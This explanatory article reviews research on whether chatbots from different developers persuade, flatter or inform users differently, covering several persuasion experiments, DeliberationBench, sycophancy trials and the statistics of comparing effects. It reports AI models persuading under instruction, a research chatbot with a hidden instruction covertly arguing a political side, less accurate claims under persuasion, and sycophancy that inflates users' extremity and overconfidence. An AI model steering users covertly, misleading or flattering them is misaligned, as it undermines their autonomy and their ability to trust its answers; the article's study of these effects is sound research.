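# Do different AI model families affect their users differently?

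## What does it mean to say that chatbots affect their users differently?

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. The best known run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to answer or continue a piece of writing. They include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Meta also publishes the Llama models for others to build on. People ask chatbots about politics, health and money, and some turn to them for company. A conversation may therefore change someone's beliefs, mood or decisions, and the change may depend on which company's chatbot they used.

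Suppose a voter cannot decide whether the US federal minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour. On Monday she asks ChatGPT, and by the evening she leans towards yes. On Tuesday she asks Claude the same question and ends the day less sure. This does not show that the two chatbots affected her differently, because ChatGPT had already changed her mind before she asked Claude, and she might have wavered without talking to either. It is also unclear exactly what she compared.

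A *model family* is the series of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Claude or GPT. A *model version* is one fixed release within a family, such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The voter used a *product*, which is a model version together with its hidden instructions, memory, voice, interface and price. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page, the company's web and phone apps begin every conversation with instructions to the model. Anthropic revises these instructions from time to time and publishes only part of them. The revisions do not apply to the API (application programming interface), through which outside software, including most researchers' software, sends text to a model.

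A *user outcome* is something researchers measure in a person after they use a chatbot, such as a belief, a loneliness score or the quality of a choice. A *behavioural test* scores only what a model writes. For example, counting how often a model praises bad business plans is a behavioural test, while finding out whether the people whose plans it praised went on to invest measures a user outcome.

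### Three comparisons

One way to compare two models is to give both the same instruction, for example to talk the voter out of supporting the rise. The result shows what each model can do for somebody who wants to use it that way. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran such a comparison with models from four developers, and their figures show that the choice of instruction matters too. Told simply to persuade, GPT-5 raised the share of people taking its side by 20.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 17.4. Told to persuade by giving information, GPT-5 managed 11.0 points and Claude 20.3. (The statistical errors on these numbers are large.)

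A second kind of comparison looks at *default behaviour*, meaning how a model acts when nobody has instructed it to persuade, flatter or befriend the user. This matters because most users never ask a chatbot to change their minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came close to making this comparison. It had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, which acted only as a discussion partner. Most participants discussed policy proposals. Their views changed by amounts that looked similar across the models.

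The voter compared products as sold, so a difference could come from the model or from anything the company has added around it, and those additions can matter a good deal. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, once through the API and once through the chat window. For each of nine tests, they ranked the systems by their API results and again by their chat results. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

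One of the nine tests measured *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, support or flatter the user regardless of merit. It used posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, each paired with a version rewritten to reverse the moral position. A model lost marks if it sided with the writer both times, so higher scores meant less sycophancy. Through the API, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6 and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 67.6. In the chat window, Claude fell to 44.2 and GPT rose to 70.6. Wang and colleagues warn against using their data to rank companies, because the number and type of accounts differed and they could not confirm that the chat window and the API served exactly the same model. The test also measured only behaviour, so it shows that a product can behave differently from its model, but not whether users are affected differently.

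The product built around a model does not always change its behaviour in the same direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in long conversations with another model that played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT window, while GPT-5 showed less through the API.

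Suppose chatbot A persuades far better than chatbot B when both are told to persuade. With no instructions, the two models could still shift opinion by the same small amount. As sold, B could shift opinion more than A because A's maker has added a hidden instruction to present both sides. A report that "A is more persuasive" is therefore incomplete without the condition under which the chatbots were compared.

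### Measuring one effect

We cannot separate the chatbots' influence on the voter from everything else that was going on during those two evenings. We can do so with an experiment that uses many people and assigns them to groups by chance. Say 400 people sign up, and a coin toss for each person sends about half of them to discuss the minimum wage with chatbot A. This *random assignment* makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about. If people pick their own chatbot, the groups may have differed before they chose, a problem known as *selection*.

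The other half form the *control group*, which goes through everything except the conversation of interest. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, the control group chatted with the same models about travel. Suppose that afterwards the people who talked to A rate their support for the $15 wage at 56 out of 100 on average, and the control group rates it at 52. The *average effect* of A is 4 points. The average would be the same if everyone moved by 4 points or if one person in ten moved by 40 and the rest didn't move.

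Whether 4 points is a big effect depends on how much people's answers vary. The *standard deviation* measures this spread. If it is 20 points, the effect of A is 4/20, or 0.2 standard deviations. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people would then be within 20 points of the average. Researchers use this unit to compare effects measured on different scales. For example, a 1-point effect on a loneliness questionnaire with a standard deviation of 5 points is also 0.2 standard deviations.

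If researchers repeated the experiment with 400 new people, they would not get exactly 4 points again. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one repetition to the next. For a group's average, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so 20/√200, or about 1.4 points, for each half. For the gap between the halves, it is 2.0 points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, in this case from 0.1 to 7.9. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. The interval from this experiment just excludes zero, so by the usual convention the effect of A is "statistically significant".

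### Comparing two effects

A second experiment of the same size tests chatbot B and finds an effect of 2 points, again with a standard error of 2.0. The interval runs from −1.9 to 5.9, which includes zero, so B's effect is not statistically significant. The headline would be that A has an effect and B does not.

This does not show that A and B differ. The gap between them is 2 points, and nobody has yet asked how uncertain that gap is. For two independent estimates, Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, give the rule:

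SE(A−B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

The squared standard errors add because each estimate has its own random error, and subtracting one estimate from the other removes neither error. In the example, the standard error of the gap is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8, and the interval for the gap runs from −3.5 to 7.5. The data are therefore consistent with A being much stronger, the two being equal, or B being somewhat stronger. In the pooled trials that Altman and Bland use as an illustration, hormone therapy cut fractures by a statistically significant 33% in younger women and a nonsignificant 12% in older women. A test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.2, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

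Scientists often make mistakes when comparing two effects. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011), a review of 513 articles in leading journals, found 78 that compared two effects correctly and 79 that inferred a difference because one effect was statistically significant and the other was not.

The rule needs a correction when A and B share a control group, as they do in most trials that test several chatbots at once. If the control group happens to score unusually low, both effects look too large by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other cancels the error. The gap is simply the average of A's users minus the average of B's users, and in the example its standard error falls from 2.8 to 2.0. Because the rule overstates the standard error in these trials, a gap that passes its test is stronger evidence of a real difference than the rule suggests.

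In the figures from Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.0 points under the plain instruction, with a standard error of 6.7. Claude led by 9.3 points under the information instruction, with a standard error of 6.0. Neither lead reaches the 1.96 standard errors the rule requires. The true standard errors of these leads are probably smaller, because the models shared a control group and all did better arguing for a policy than against it, which inflates each model's error in much the same way. Still, these figures alone are not enough to establish that the order flipped.

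An earlier, larger experiment in the same paper is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-4.1 by 6.5 points under the information instruction (standard error 1.6) and by 1.4 points under the plain one (standard error 1.7). Whether the instruction mattered depends on the change in the lead, since inferring an effect from a clear lead under one instruction and no clear lead under the other would repeat the same error. The lead changed by 5.1 points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 9.7, so the instruction did change the comparison, though by how much is uncertain.

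### Showing that two effects are equal

Hewitt and colleagues describe their six models' effects on people's views as "strikingly similar". They tested for differences between models on each of 12 topics and found none that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. This does not establish that the models have the same effect. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no difference. Hewitt and colleagues' study may have been too small to detect one.

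No experiment can prove that a difference is exactly zero. It can show that any difference is too small to matter, provided that somebody has said in advance how small that is. In an *equivalence test* researchers set a bound, say 3 points either way, and ask whether the data rule out a gap of +3 or more and also a gap of −3 or less. Each of these one-sided tests allows a 5% chance of error, and passing both amounts to having the 90% confidence interval fall wholly inside the bounds. Combined with the ordinary test this gives four possible verdicts, here with invented numbers:

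| Gap between A and B (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict with a bound of 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.9 to 5.9 | −1.3 to 5.3 | Undetermined |
| 5.0 | 0.45 | 4.1 to 5.9 | 4.3 to 5.7 | Different |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.4 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 1.2 | Equivalent |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.6 to 2.4 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Different from zero, but too little to matter |

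The hard part is choosing the bound. Medical researchers can sometimes base it on what patients report. *Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide to these methods, gives the example of lower back pain, where people say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal" after a change of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Hewitt and colleagues tested for differences and not for equivalence, so their finding is best read as "no difference detected".

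### From one version to a whole family

Even a precise comparison of two versions is weak evidence about the families they come from. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told a range of models to persuade British adults on political issues. Two of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025. The older version moved opinion by 8.62 points and the newer by 11.76, while xAI's Grok-3 moved it by 9.05. OpenAI would have looked about level with xAI if the study had included only the older GPT-4o, but clearly ahead if it had included only the newer one.

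Recruiting more people does not help with this, because it reduces the standard error for the versions tested but still leaves only one version per family. Measuring one Dane and one Swede more precisely would not show which country has taller people. Versions on sale at the same time can also differ widely. The three Claude versions that Wang and colleagues tested scored 44.2, 66.2 and 68.1 on the sycophancy test in the chat window. And a name does not always identify a single version. Kirgis and colleagues compared results from the same API label for GPT-5 in August and October 2025. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about ten to one in August, but the balance had reversed by October.

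To show that a model family has a distinct effect on users, researchers need to test several versions from each developer and find that the differences between families are clearly larger than the differences within them. Chen and colleagues begin to do this for Claude, which ranked first in both of their experiments, with Sonnet 4 in one and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, in the other. Grok ranked last in both, but they tested the same version, Grok 4, each time.

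## Do some models persuade more when they are told to persuade?

Some do. In two experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude persuaded more people than Grok did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The rest of the ranking is much less certain, and where OpenAI's models rank depends on how the instruction to persuade is worded.

### Seven models and a campaign advert

The experiments involved 19,145 people in total, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in August 2025, assigned each of 12,988 people one of two issues, whether to raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour or whether to make illegal immigrants eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. The chatbots always argued against the minimum wage rise and in favour of the tuition policy. Participants outside the control group were randomly assigned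 to talk to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, with either the plain instruction or the one about giving information. A typical conversation lasted seven turns, in which the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot 614. The control group got a *placebo* with no persuasive content, either a video unrelated to politics or a blank page.

Afterwards everyone rated their agreement with the policy on a five-point scale, and the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no. An effect of 10 points in these experiments therefore means that ten more people in every hundred took the chatbot's side than did in the placebo group.

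On immigration, another group watched a 30 to 60 second video of a human advocate making the case. The video raised support by 13.5 points (standard error 1.3), while the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 (0.9). On the minimum wage, a technical fault blanked out the advert, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate of its effect from their earlier study, 9.7 points. Adjusting for differences between the two samples reduced this to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration comparison is better because participants were randomly assigned to the video or a chatbot. But a short video and a seven-turn conversation differ in length and form as well as in who is arguing, so the result doesn't isolate the AI's skill.

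The differences between the chatbots were smaller than the gap between the video advert and even the weakest chatbot. On immigration, the weakest, Grok 4, beat the advert by 5.3 points, while the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4, beat Grok by 3.6. The minimum wage figures show the same pattern.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and no advert. It used newer models from three of the developers and kept Grok 4. This time the chatbots argued against each participant's initial view. The models almost always did as the researchers asked, so refusals do not explain the results. (In one conversation, Claude declined to argue a side and discussed both.) The table gives the effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

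| Model | All conversations | Minimum wage only | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 (5.1) | 16.7 (1.4) | 17.4 (5.4) | 20.3 (5.2) |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 (2.9) | 14.5 (1.4) | 20.4 (4.0) | 11.0 (2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 (4.2) | 13.6 (1.4) | 15.9 (4.7) | 13.6 (3.7) |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 (3.0) | 10.7 (1.4) | 10.4 (2.3) | 13.7 (4.0) |

### Which gaps are real?

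Across all conversations, top-ranked Claude leads bottom-ranked Grok by 6.9 points. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is 5.9, so the true difference could be zero.

This is too pessimistic, because each model's pooled error also includes how much its effect varied across four kinds of debate (two issues, each argued in two directions). Claude moved opponents of a policy towards it by 26.2 points but moved supporters away by only 11.8. The other models also moved opponents more than supporters, so much of this variation would cancel out in a direct comparison between models.

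The minimum wage results are largely free of this problem. Each model's standard error there is 1.4 points, so the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.0. Claude's lead over Grok is 6.0 points (95% interval 2.1 to 9.9), which is clearly above zero. Its leads over GPT-5, 2.2 points (−1.7 to 6.1), and Gemini 3, 3.1 points (−0.8 to 7.0), could each be chance. GPT-5 leads Grok by 3.8 points, and the interval just includes zero. But the models shared a placebo group, so the true errors are somewhat smaller and that lead may well be real. The order of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 remains uncertain.

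The first experiment supports the gap between Claude and Grok. Claude Sonnet 4 led Grok 4 by an average of 3.4 points across the two issues, with a standard error of about 1.3. The evidence that Grok came last in that experiment is weaker. Grok trailed GPT-4.1 by 0.2 points on immigration but led it by 1.0 on the minimum wage, and Grok came last on the minimum wage only when the researchers used the full five-point scale.

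### A different instruction, a different order

In the table, GPT-5 ranks first under the plain instruction and last under the information instruction. It fell by 9.4 points, with a standard error of about 4.9, so this result alone might be due to chance. The first experiment makes that less likely, because GPT-4.1 also fell there, from 17.1 to 12.7 points, and the interval for that drop (about 1.2 to 7.6 points) excludes zero.

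Chen and colleagues also conclude that the information instruction makes Claude and Grok more persuasive, but the evidence for this is weak. Claude gained 0.7 points in the first experiment and 2.9 in the second, and Grok gained 0.8 and 3.3. Each gain is smaller than its standard error. The experiments give fairly good evidence that the instruction made two OpenAI models less persuasive.

Earlier results suggest that GPT models can argue well from facts. Chen and colleagues took the wording of their information instruction from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where it was the most persuasive of the eight instructions tested. It raised the average effect in those experiments from 8.34 to 10.60 points, and the strongest OpenAI models in that study, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, were most persuasive when using it. (These points measure how far the average answer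 moved on a scale from 0 to 100, so they can't be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' shares of people.) The two teams used different issues and outcome measures, which could have contributed to the reversal, as could changes that OpenAI made between versions.

Someone who wanted to sway voters with a chatbot could try several instructions and keep the one that worked best, so for that risk each model's higher score is probably more relevant than its average over the two instructions tested. On their better instructions, GPT-5 scores 20.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 20.3, Gemini 3 scores 15.9 and Grok 4 scores 13.7. Taking the higher of two noisy scores biases every model's result upward, and someone could try many more than two instructions. Even so, Claude's lead over GPT-5 in the headline ranking seems to result from including an instruction that worked poorly for GPT-5.

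### Where the differences come from

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, and found only partial support for the idea that bigger models persuade better. They gave a set of freely available models of different sizes the same *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable chatbot. Among these models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of 1.8 points in persuasion. Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was 0.3 points and could have been zero.

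The March 2025 GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it also scored 3.5 points higher than the August 2024 GPT-4o, which is thought to be the same size. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers projected for a model with a hundred times the computing power of the largest then available. A developer can therefore change a model's persuasiveness substantially without making it bigger.

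Outsiders can do some of this too. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best, and had a small Llama model send that reply each time. The Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o.

In those experiments, the more persuasive models made more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and among models post-trained by their developers, the number of claims accounted for 75% of the variation in effects. The March 2025 GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the others, but 62% of its claims were accurate under the information instruction, compared with 78% under the others. Inaccuracy itself did not seem to help, since telling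 a Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, used 12 models across three elections. Conversations of about six minutes moved support for US presidential candidates by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that the models in both persuade "by providing many factual claims that support their side". The two studies' rankings of models are now out of date, because the newest models they included were GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

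Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that prominent use of sources and numbers had no detectable relation to how much people were persuaded. They had GPT-5 mini read small batches of conversations and suggest why one model or instruction did better than another. They turned its suggestions into a list of ten strategies, and GPT-5.2 scored 4,790 conversations on each, from 1 to 5. Urging people to act, for example by calling their state representative, had the strongest positive relation to persuasion, and GPT-5 under the plain instruction did this far more than the others. Rebutting the user and dwelling on tradeoffs were both associated with less persuasion.

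These are correlations, and the direction of cause is unclear. A chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the user has already changed their mind. The correlations also barely changed when the researchers compared only conversations with the same model and instruction, so they may explain why one conversation with GPT-5 went better than another but not why GPT-5 did better than Grok. The findings disagree with the earlier studies partly because the studies measured different things. A chatbot that makes thirty factual claims without naming a source would score high on a count of claims but low on a rating for evidence.

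An experiment that deliberately limited claims provides better evidence about them. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models against human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. In the first study, the AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

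The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching and limited the AI to human length and speed in some conversations. The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Because the limits also slowed the AI's replies, this doesn't prove that the drop in claims alone eliminated the lead. But it suggests that a developer could move a model up or down a persuasion ranking just by changing how much it writes.

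### Does Claude lead in other trials?

The six models in the contest with human experts were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, ranks the two Claude models above those from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so two more versions of Claude have ranked highly. The ranking alone doesn't show how large or certain the gaps were. Every model in the studies of opinion also received an information-based instruction, the kind under which Claude did best and GPT-5 worst in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, so the result doesn't show whether Claude would still lead if the models could choose how to persuade.

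A model that is good at changing opinions may not be good at changing behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chatbot's effects on attitudes and actions could be unrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. Their own test of behaviour can't show how models differ, because it used only Opus 4.6, with an instruction chosen for fundraising. The model got people to give an extra 21.3% of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 6.6% for professional canvassers.

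*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) includes a smaller randomised comparison. In a pilot with 1,000 people, either Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, argued against the participant's view of a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Claude moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek by 0.56. If these estimates were independent, the gap of 0.26 would have a standard error of 0.14 and fall just short of statistical significance. But both effects were measured against the same placebo group. If the three groups were about the same size, the standard error would be nearer 0.10 and the gap would be significant.

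Claude's record is therefore fairly good in tests of several versions by three research teams. These tests covered a few political issues, mostly with Claude instructed to use information, and newer versions would need new tests.

### From one conversation to eight weeks

Nearly all these figures measure opinion a few minutes after a conversation that researchers arranged. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. When the 2026 team followed up five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A 6-point gap between two models would shrink to less than 1 point if it faded at the same rate.

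Velez and colleagues studied persuasion among people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other familiar features. After 3,160 registered voters had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income when the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation. The rest used the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy at the end.

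Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Expressed as a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert campaign gained 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation 21 (16.9 to 24.9). The open conversation was about as persuasive as those in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so unusually stubborn participants can't explain the small covert effect.

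This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to mention it. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it usually wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

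The rarity of persuasive conversations only partly explains the small effect. Adjusting for people who never received one only doubles the estimate, to 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings received over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. In a side experiment on the same service, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a similar instruction to present it favourably to some of them. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the topic was different, but it suggests that a passing remark persuades much less than a conversation about the subject.

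One-session experiments would therefore have overstated the effect in ordinary use about tenfold in this case. A company that pushed harder might persuade people more than Velez and colleagues did, since their instruction was deliberately restrained and they did no special training. It would also run more risk of discovery. Even with this restrained instruction, people in the covert group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

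It is still unclear whether the models rank in the same order when they persuade covertly. A covert persuader has to notice openings and change the subject smoothly, and the model that argues best when someone has agreed to listen may not be the best at that. In simulated exchanges, DeepSeek argued its assigned side in 45 of 60 cases and Claude in 53, a difference that could be due to chance. The main experiment can't show which model is more persuasive because participants chose between the two themselves, and only 28% ever tried Claude during the eight weeks. Its control group also used the same models, so the experiment measured the effect of the hidden instruction rather than how the models affect opinions without one. *DeliberationBench* comes closer to addressing that second question.

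A trial that did assign models at random would have to be very large to detect a difference between them. Suppose Claude's covert effect were the full 0.034 standard deviations and DeepSeek's were smaller in the same proportion as in the pilot, or about 0.023. The gap would be 0.011. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need a standard error of about 0.004, which is roughly the gap divided by 2.8. Velez and colleagues' estimate had a standard error of 0.018 with 2,566 people answering the final survey. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, so the same design would need nearly 60,000.

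## Do models shift views differently when they only discuss an issue?

Most people who discuss a political issue with a chatbot are using a model that hasn't been told to persuade them. *DeliberationBench*, the main experiment comparing models in this situation, found no clear differences in how they changed people's views. But it could have missed fairly large differences, and other studies suggest how such differences might arise.

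### A standard for good influence

A chatbot that changes someone's mind may have misled them or told them something useful. Hewitt and colleagues wanted a way to tell the two apart, and one that people could accept even if they disagreed about which policies are right. They chose the *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

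Hewitt and colleagues argue that deliberative polling is a good kind of influence because people hear opposing views, learn relevant facts and change their minds for reasons they accept. If a chatbot shifts opinion in the same directions as a deliberative poll, that is some evidence that its influence is benign, but not proof, because it could produce the same shifts by worse means. A chatbot could also shift opinion differently from the poll for a good reason, such as supplying a fact that the poll's participants never heard.

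The comparison used 65 proposals on 12 topics, taken from four American polls from 2019 to 2023. Six topics were political, such as emissions targets, taxes and voting rules. The other six were about chatbots, including how human-like they should be.

### Six models as discussion partners

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 4,088 participants a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest talked to their model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals in their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. In the policy discussions, the model's only instruction was not to reveal its name or maker. Participants received an editable opening message that asked the model to be their discussion partner. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

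Answers to the political proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points in either direction, and answers to the proposals about chatbots moved by 1.30. Some of this movement is noise, because people rarely give the same answers twice, but views moved significantly more than in the travel group. About 44% of people said the discussion had changed their views.

The researchers then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no significant correlation, and Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issue caused people to move in the same direction as the polls. That is plausible, but they report no direct test of whether the correlation differed between the discussion and travel groups. The travel group was also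 only a third as large, which made a correlation harder to detect.

Unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring people's views closer together. The standard deviation of answers fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by 0.11 after the political discussions and 0.10 after those about chatbots. The rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the discussions may not have caused it. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than a person with opposing views would, but they did not test this.

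### How large a difference could the experiment have missed?

Of the 12 topics, each tested separately for differences between models, only emissions targets gave a significant result (p = 0.01). If the models were identical, 12 independent tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the models differ.

Each test had only about 43 people per model, because the three-quarters of participants who discussed policy were spread over 72 combinations of model and topic. With groups that small, a gap between two models would need to be about 0.7 points, or 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, to have an 80% chance of detection. This estimate assumes that changes on a political proposal follow a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, in which case an average movement of 0.94 points in either direction implies a standard deviation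 of about 1.2. The standard error of the gap is then 1.2 × √(2/43), or about 0.26 points.

That is a large gap. The models in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinion by an average of 8 to 11 points on a 100-point scale when told to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, one model could therefore have had a substantial effect on a topic while another had none, and the test might well have missed it. (The actual tests combined several proposals and all six models, so their sensitivity would differ somewhat from this estimate.)

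Hewitt and colleagues also compare the models across topics, with about 510 people per model. This comparison is more precise, but it measures only how much people's views changed, not in which direction. If one model made people more supportive of a wealth tax and another made them less supportive, the two could look identical.

The researchers do not report confidence intervals for the gaps between models, but they have published their data, so someone could run a better test. For example, the test could label each political proposal as left-wing or right-wing and measure how far each model moved people left or right. This would combine all six political topics into one comparison, with about 255 people per model. Under the same assumptions, that is roughly enough people to show that two models' effects are within 0.3 points of each other, if the effects are equal. The test would still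 miss differences that cancel out between topics, such as a model that pushes people left on taxes and right on voting rules.

### Do people move further with a model they like?

Participants also rated how accurate, compelling and enjoyable their conversation was, and the models differed substantially on these ratings. DeepSeek did well on all three, while GPT-5 scored significantly lower than the other models on most. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that what users notice about a model may have little to do with how it changes their views.

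They may be right. GPT-5 had the largest effect of the four models under the plain instruction in the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, so a model that people enjoy less in one setting can still persuade them in another. But the contrast in *DeliberationBench* is partly due to sample size. The researchers could average the ratings over all topics, with about 510 people per model, while each test of views had 43, so a difference in ratings was much easier to detect than a difference in influence.

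### What happens when a chatbot simply agrees?

An instruction can change a model's influence even if it doesn't specify which side to take. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first of their three experiments, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o about either gun control or cats and dogs. For the gun control discussions, the researchers told GPT-4o to validate whatever views the participant held, told it to challenge them, or gave it no instruction.

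Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeable chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging one made views 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without an instruction did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. This is somewhat reassuring, because the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-4o notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But with only about 270 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

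The second experiment used GPT-5 and three other political issues, and the third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), every chatbot in the third experiment had an instruction, so the experiment could not compare the models' default behaviour.

The third experiment helps explain how agreeable chatbots affect people. When the chatbots supplied facts, the agreeable ones left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable ones did, but there was no detectable difference when they only validated or disagreed. A one-sided choice of facts therefore seems to matter more than flattery.

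The participants didn't notice this slant. They considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which suggests that users can't reliably tell whether a model is influencing them.

Rathje and colleagues also found that agreeable chatbots made people more likely to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This may not hold in other settings. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot over three weeks. When comparing themselves with the average person, those who used a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those who used a neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

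### Looking up facts

People also form political beliefs when they use a chatbot to look things up. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people just after the UK's 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or up to 13% of eligible voters, had used one for information about politics or current affairs.

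The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,147 people, who researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral, and the others used a search engine. Everyone rated their agreement with eight true statements and eight false ones before and after doing the research.

Doing research increased belief in the true statements relative to the false ones by 0.26 on the scale of the statistical analysis. The gain was 0.02 larger with chatbots than with search, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. They say their result supports equivalence because the interval contains this whole range, but equivalence requires the interval to lie inside the range. Chatbot users could have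 learned anywhere from about a third less to half more than search users. The result is therefore "undetermined" in the terms used earlier for equivalence tests.

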